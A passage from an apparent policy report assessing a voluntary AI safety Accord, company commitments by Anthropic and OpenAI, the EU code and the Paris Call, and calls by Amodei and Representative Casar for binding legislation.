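It is hard to credit the Accord with much of this, because more than two weeks before they signed, Anthropic had promised to admit independent evaluators and OpenAI had promised to match it. Both companies also wanted common limits that went beyond the Accord. They resemble firms B and C in the illustration, both of which would have accepted a stricter text. A better test of the Accord is whether it changes the behaviour of companies that did not already favour such measures.

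The EU code had a clearer influence on OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which covers harmful manipulation. The Paris Call was only three weeks old at the end of November, so it was too early to judge it by its promised repository and common framework.

Amodei welcomed the voluntary Accord but argued that even one company backing out of its commitments is enough to endanger the public, and he wants Congress to make the main safeguards compulsory. Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI with Senator Bernie Sanders, thinks Amodei's plan is too weak but agrees that legislation is needed. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," he replied, as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).
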